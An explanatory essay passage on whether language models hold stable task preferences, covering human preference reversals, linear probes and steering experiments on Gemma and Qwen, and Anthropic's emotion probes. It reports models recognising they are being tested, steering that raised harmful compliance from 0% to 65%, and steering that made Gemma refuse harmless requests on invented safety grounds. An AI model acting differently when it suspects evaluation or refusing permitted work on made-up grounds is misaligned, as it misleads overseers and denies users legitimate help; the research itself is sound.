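Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, as Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote when it refused two harmful requests. Wang and colleagues think this threatens their results less than it threatens most evaluations, because their models had to work on the task they picked and no answer was obviously right. The first reason assumes that having to do a dull task matters to the model, which is part of what is in dispute. The second is more convincing, at least for harmless tasks, but a model choosing between a user's interests and its own could easily guess which answer looks good. Recognising a test doesn't explain order effects, though, since the prompt looks equally like a test in both orders. In alignment tests, Anthropic inhibited Mythos Preview's internal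 representations of being evaluated, and it could do the same in a task tournament to see whether the choices change.

### People's preferences also depend on the question

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described an effect now called preference reversal. They offered people pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a modest win and the other with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one.

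Here is an example with invented numbers. The safer gamble pays $10 with a probability of 90%, and the riskier one pays $90 with a probability of 10%, so each is worth $9 on average. Someone chooses the safer gamble, but prices it at $8 and the riskier one at $12. Taken at face value, her answers go round in a circle:

1. She prefers the safer gamble to the riskier one.
2. The riskier one is worth $12 to her.
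3. She prefers $12 to $8.
4. The safer gamble is worth $8 to her, so by this chain she prefers it to itself.

The usual explanation is that setting a price and choosing draw attention to different features. A price is a sum of money, so people who set one start from the size of the prize. When they choose, the chance of winning matters more to them. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Slovic argued in 1995 that people construct preferences when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than reporting a complete preference ordering they already have.

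The effect isn't limited to gambles. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes an experiment by Tversky and colleagues with two options, each scored on two criteria. When 104 people chose between them, 48% picked the first option. Another 170 people filled in a missing score for the second option so that the two would be equally good, and their answers implied that only 12% favoured the first. Decision theorists say that such results violate procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference. Changing a model's answer format tests this assumption, while paraphrasing its prompt tests description invariance, the corresponding assumption about rewording.

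Unstable answers alone don't show that a model has no preferences, since people give unstable answers too, and the same argument would show that they have none. But this comparison doesn't show that models have preferences either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* distinguishes constructed preferences from "non-attitudes", where there is no underlying preference. For example, someone who has never heard of a proposed law may tick "agree" on a survey one day and "disagree" the next.

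The pattern of the changes can help tell the two apart. Preference reversals between gambles go in a predictable direction and involve things that matter to a gambler, the money and the chance of winning it, whereas a code block has nothing to do with purpose in life. But people are also sensitive to irrelevant details such as wording and option order, and models may have learned some of this sensitivity because companies train them partly on people's choices between answers.

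### Predicting choices from inside the model

Changes in behaviour can't show whether a model evaluates a task before anyone asks it to choose. For that, researchers have looked at activations, the numbers a model computes at each of its layers as it processes text. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the weights set to predict something of interest. Gilg and colleagues used one to predict task choices:

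1. Gemma-3-27B and the larger open model Qwen-3.5-122B chose which of two tasks to complete, many times over, with the order of the tasks randomised.
2. The researchers fitted a single rating to each task from these choices.
3. They then gave the model each task alone, without a rival or any question about preference, and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt.
4. They trained the probe on 4,000 tasks and tested it on tasks it hadn't seen.

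The predicted ratings correlated with the measured ones at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. A probe could do this by recognising popular topics, so the researchers also trained it on all topics but one and tested it on the one left out. The correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87. They also trained a probe on a text encoder, a program that turns text into numbers but doesn't make choices. It predicted the ratings less well than probes trained on the models' own activations, particularly for topics it hadn't seen.

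The researchers then changed the prompt to see whether the probe's scores would change along with the models' choices. They used statements such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", covering several subjects. Changes in the probe's scores for tasks on those subjects correlated at about 0.95 with changes in how often the models chose those tasks. In a harder test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography from saying that the person liked a subject to saying that they disliked it. Out of 50 tasks, the one on that subject had the largest change in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

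The results for characters were more mixed. When the researchers read Gemma's probe after a reply that carried out the request, it normally scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but under the cruel character it scored the harmful ones higher. The scores didn't reverse for Gemma's probe before the reply, for Qwen's probe or for the text encoder's. Gemma's default probe predicted the cruel character's ratings of individual tasks with a correlation of only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Assuming that the cruel character shares the assistant's tastes does worse, with a correlation of −0.15.

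To test whether this signal can affect choices, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The direction is the probe's list of weights, treated as an arrow in the space of activations. At the strongest setting they reported, Gemma chose the task with the direction added about 99% of the time, compared with 1% when they reversed the signs. A random direction had no effect. Adding the probe's direction throughout a prompt also raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, while subtracting it made Gemma refuse some harmless requests on invented safety grounds. Because the direction affects both task choice and refusal, it is harder to separate a dislike of harmful tasks from trained refusal.

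In a last experiment, the researchers ran the same pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of one prompt into the other. In a sample of 200 prompts, this reversed the choice about 84% of the time. When the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks, copying still reversed the choice 31% of the time, so the activations carried information about both the preferred task and its position. A model has to keep track of where its chosen task is, so carrying position information isn't itself a bias. But a habit of picking the first option could work through the same information, without any change in the model's preference between the tasks.

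### Emotion probes under four wordings

Anthropic used a different kind of probe on Mythos Preview. It built probes for emotion concepts from the model's activations on stories in which characters feel particular emotions. It then read these probes just before the model began each task, and correlated the readings with the task ratings from four versions of the question. These are the strongest correlations:

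| Version of the question | Higher for preferred tasks | Lower for preferred tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Awestruck 0.50, amazed 0.49, infatuated 0.47 | Indifferent −0.61, resigned −0.54, docile −0.54 |
| Casual | Awestruck 0.42, infatuated 0.42, stimulated 0.37 | Indifferent −0.54, resigned −0.49, docile −0.48 |
| Most enjoyable | Awestruck 0.42, triumphant 0.42, infatuated 0.41 | Indifferent −0.58, resigned −0.51, docile −0.50 |
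| Most helpful | Desperate 0.48, self-confident 0.38, valiant 0.37 | Bored −0.56, mystified −0.37, melancholy −0.36 |

The table shows nearly the same emotions for the first three versions and different ones for "most helpful", but this adds little to what the ratings already showed. Anthropic seems to have taken a single set of readings, with the model asked to do each task, and compared it with four sets of ratings. If so, similar ratings would produce similar correlations almost automatically, and the match would not be independent evidence that one preference lies behind the first three versions. The correlation between "awestruck" and the standard ratings is 0.50. Multiplying it by 0.73 and 0.89, the limits of the reported correlations between versions, gives 0.37 to 0.45, and the observed figure is 0.42 for both the casual and the "enjoyable" versions. For "helpful", the same calculation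 gives 0.24, which is too low to make the top three.

Some of the emotions linked to preferred tasks are unpleasant. For Claude Opus 4.6, "enraged" was among the three with the closest link. Across the four models tested, ratings rose with the intensity of the emotion (correlations of 0.35 to 0.43) but had no consistent link to how pleasant it was (−0.14 to 0.22). Anthropic concluded that preferred tasks go with heightened engagement, not necessarily with positive feelings. It also warned that the probes respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including the user, so "desperate" may top the "helpful" list because the people who most need help are desperate.

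### Why a probe can't settle the question

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information that predicts choices, but that information may not be a preference, or may be someone else's preference. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) reports that a linear probe on a model's activations picked the reply a person had preferred in about 61% of pairs. The preferences were the person's, and the model had only read the two replies. Reported accuracies also call for caution. The first version of the paper gave 84.5% for a linear probe and 95.2% for a more flexible one, and the latter fell to about 65% in the revision.

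Even the text encoder, which has no preferences, separated harmful from harmless requests better than the models' own probes did when the researchers read those probes at the end of the user's message. The probe that Gilg and colleagues trained on task choices also separated true statements from false ones, with average scores about 1.9 standard deviations apart for Gemma. They see this as a sign that the probe generalises. It could also mean that the probe picks up something broader than liking a task, such as whether the model would normally go along with a text.

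A model may also contain information that it doesn't use. Qwen's probe was more accurate than Gemma's, but in a pilot with ten pairs, adding its direction changed the choice by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma. Even in Gemma, removing the direction left the usual choice unchanged in 98% to 99% of pairs. The researchers' simplest explanation is that the choice depends on many directions at once, so removing one rarely changes it. Steering is still better evidence than correlation because it shows that the direction can change a choice, although it doesn't show that the direction normally decides it.

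### A stable preference, or one the question creates?

The best argument that a stable preference lies beneath the variation starts from that first result. If the question created the whole preference, it would be hard to see how activations recorded before anyone asked the question could predict the answer so well. Models' forced choices also agree with what they write freely. Wang and colleagues collected what models wrote when free to write anything, then used a language model to turn these texts into questions that would draw out similar answers. In forced choices, nearly every model preferred these questions to all nine categories of real questions from Quora, often by hundreds of Elo points. More capable models also had fewer circular preferences (a correlation of −0.67 across the 20 models). On this view, wording and format are sources of measurement error, and averaging over enough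 versions of the question reveals the preference.

Someone who thinks the question creates the preference can answer each point. An answer can be predictable from one option and still depend on the question. The prizes alone predict people's prices for gambles quite well, yet those prices still contradict people's choices. A language model wrote the "free writing" questions, and the same study found that models prefer well-written questions, so the quality of the writing may explain part of the result. The link between capability and coherence also depends on the tasks. For occupational work, when the researchers left out models with a strong position bias, the link weakened to −0.25, which chance could easily produce. For the Quora questions, it remained at −0.60.

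The case for construction is strongest where different procedures give firm but incompatible answers. Forced choices and the points game produced unrelated rankings of the same outcomes. A neutral option removed GPT-4o's apparent preferences between countries. A paragraph of instructions describing a character gives Gemma new preferences, which it applies across thousands of tasks. If there were a fixed preference beneath these characters, one might expect traces of it in all of them. Gilg and colleagues tested whether their probes' predictions for other characters were pulled towards the default assistant's preferences. The assistant did not stand out, and the mathematician's preferences fitted the predictions slightly better.

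A defender of stable preferences can reply that an actor who plays a villain keeps her own tastes. Developers train a model to behave as an assistant, so the choices it makes without a character prompt are more plausibly its own than those it makes as Damien Kross. People who construct a preference on the spot also still use lasting attitudes to money and risk, and training could give a model something similar. The rankings may be unrelated because their scales were never comparable, and GPT-4o may have had a slight preference that it expressed only when it had to choose one option.

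The two accounts seem to conflict most over ordinary, harmless tasks. Hardly any rewording makes a model favour sabotage, unless it tells the model to be someone else. For tasks involving poems or spreadsheets, a probe could help decide between the accounts if researchers trained it on ratings from one instrument and tested it on ratings from several others. If the preference is stable, the probe should predict all of these ratings nearly as well as it predicts a repeat of the original test. If each instrument creates its own preference, the probe should do well on close paraphrases of the original test and poorly on everything else. Gilg and colleagues have published their code, so most of the work would be collecting the new choices.
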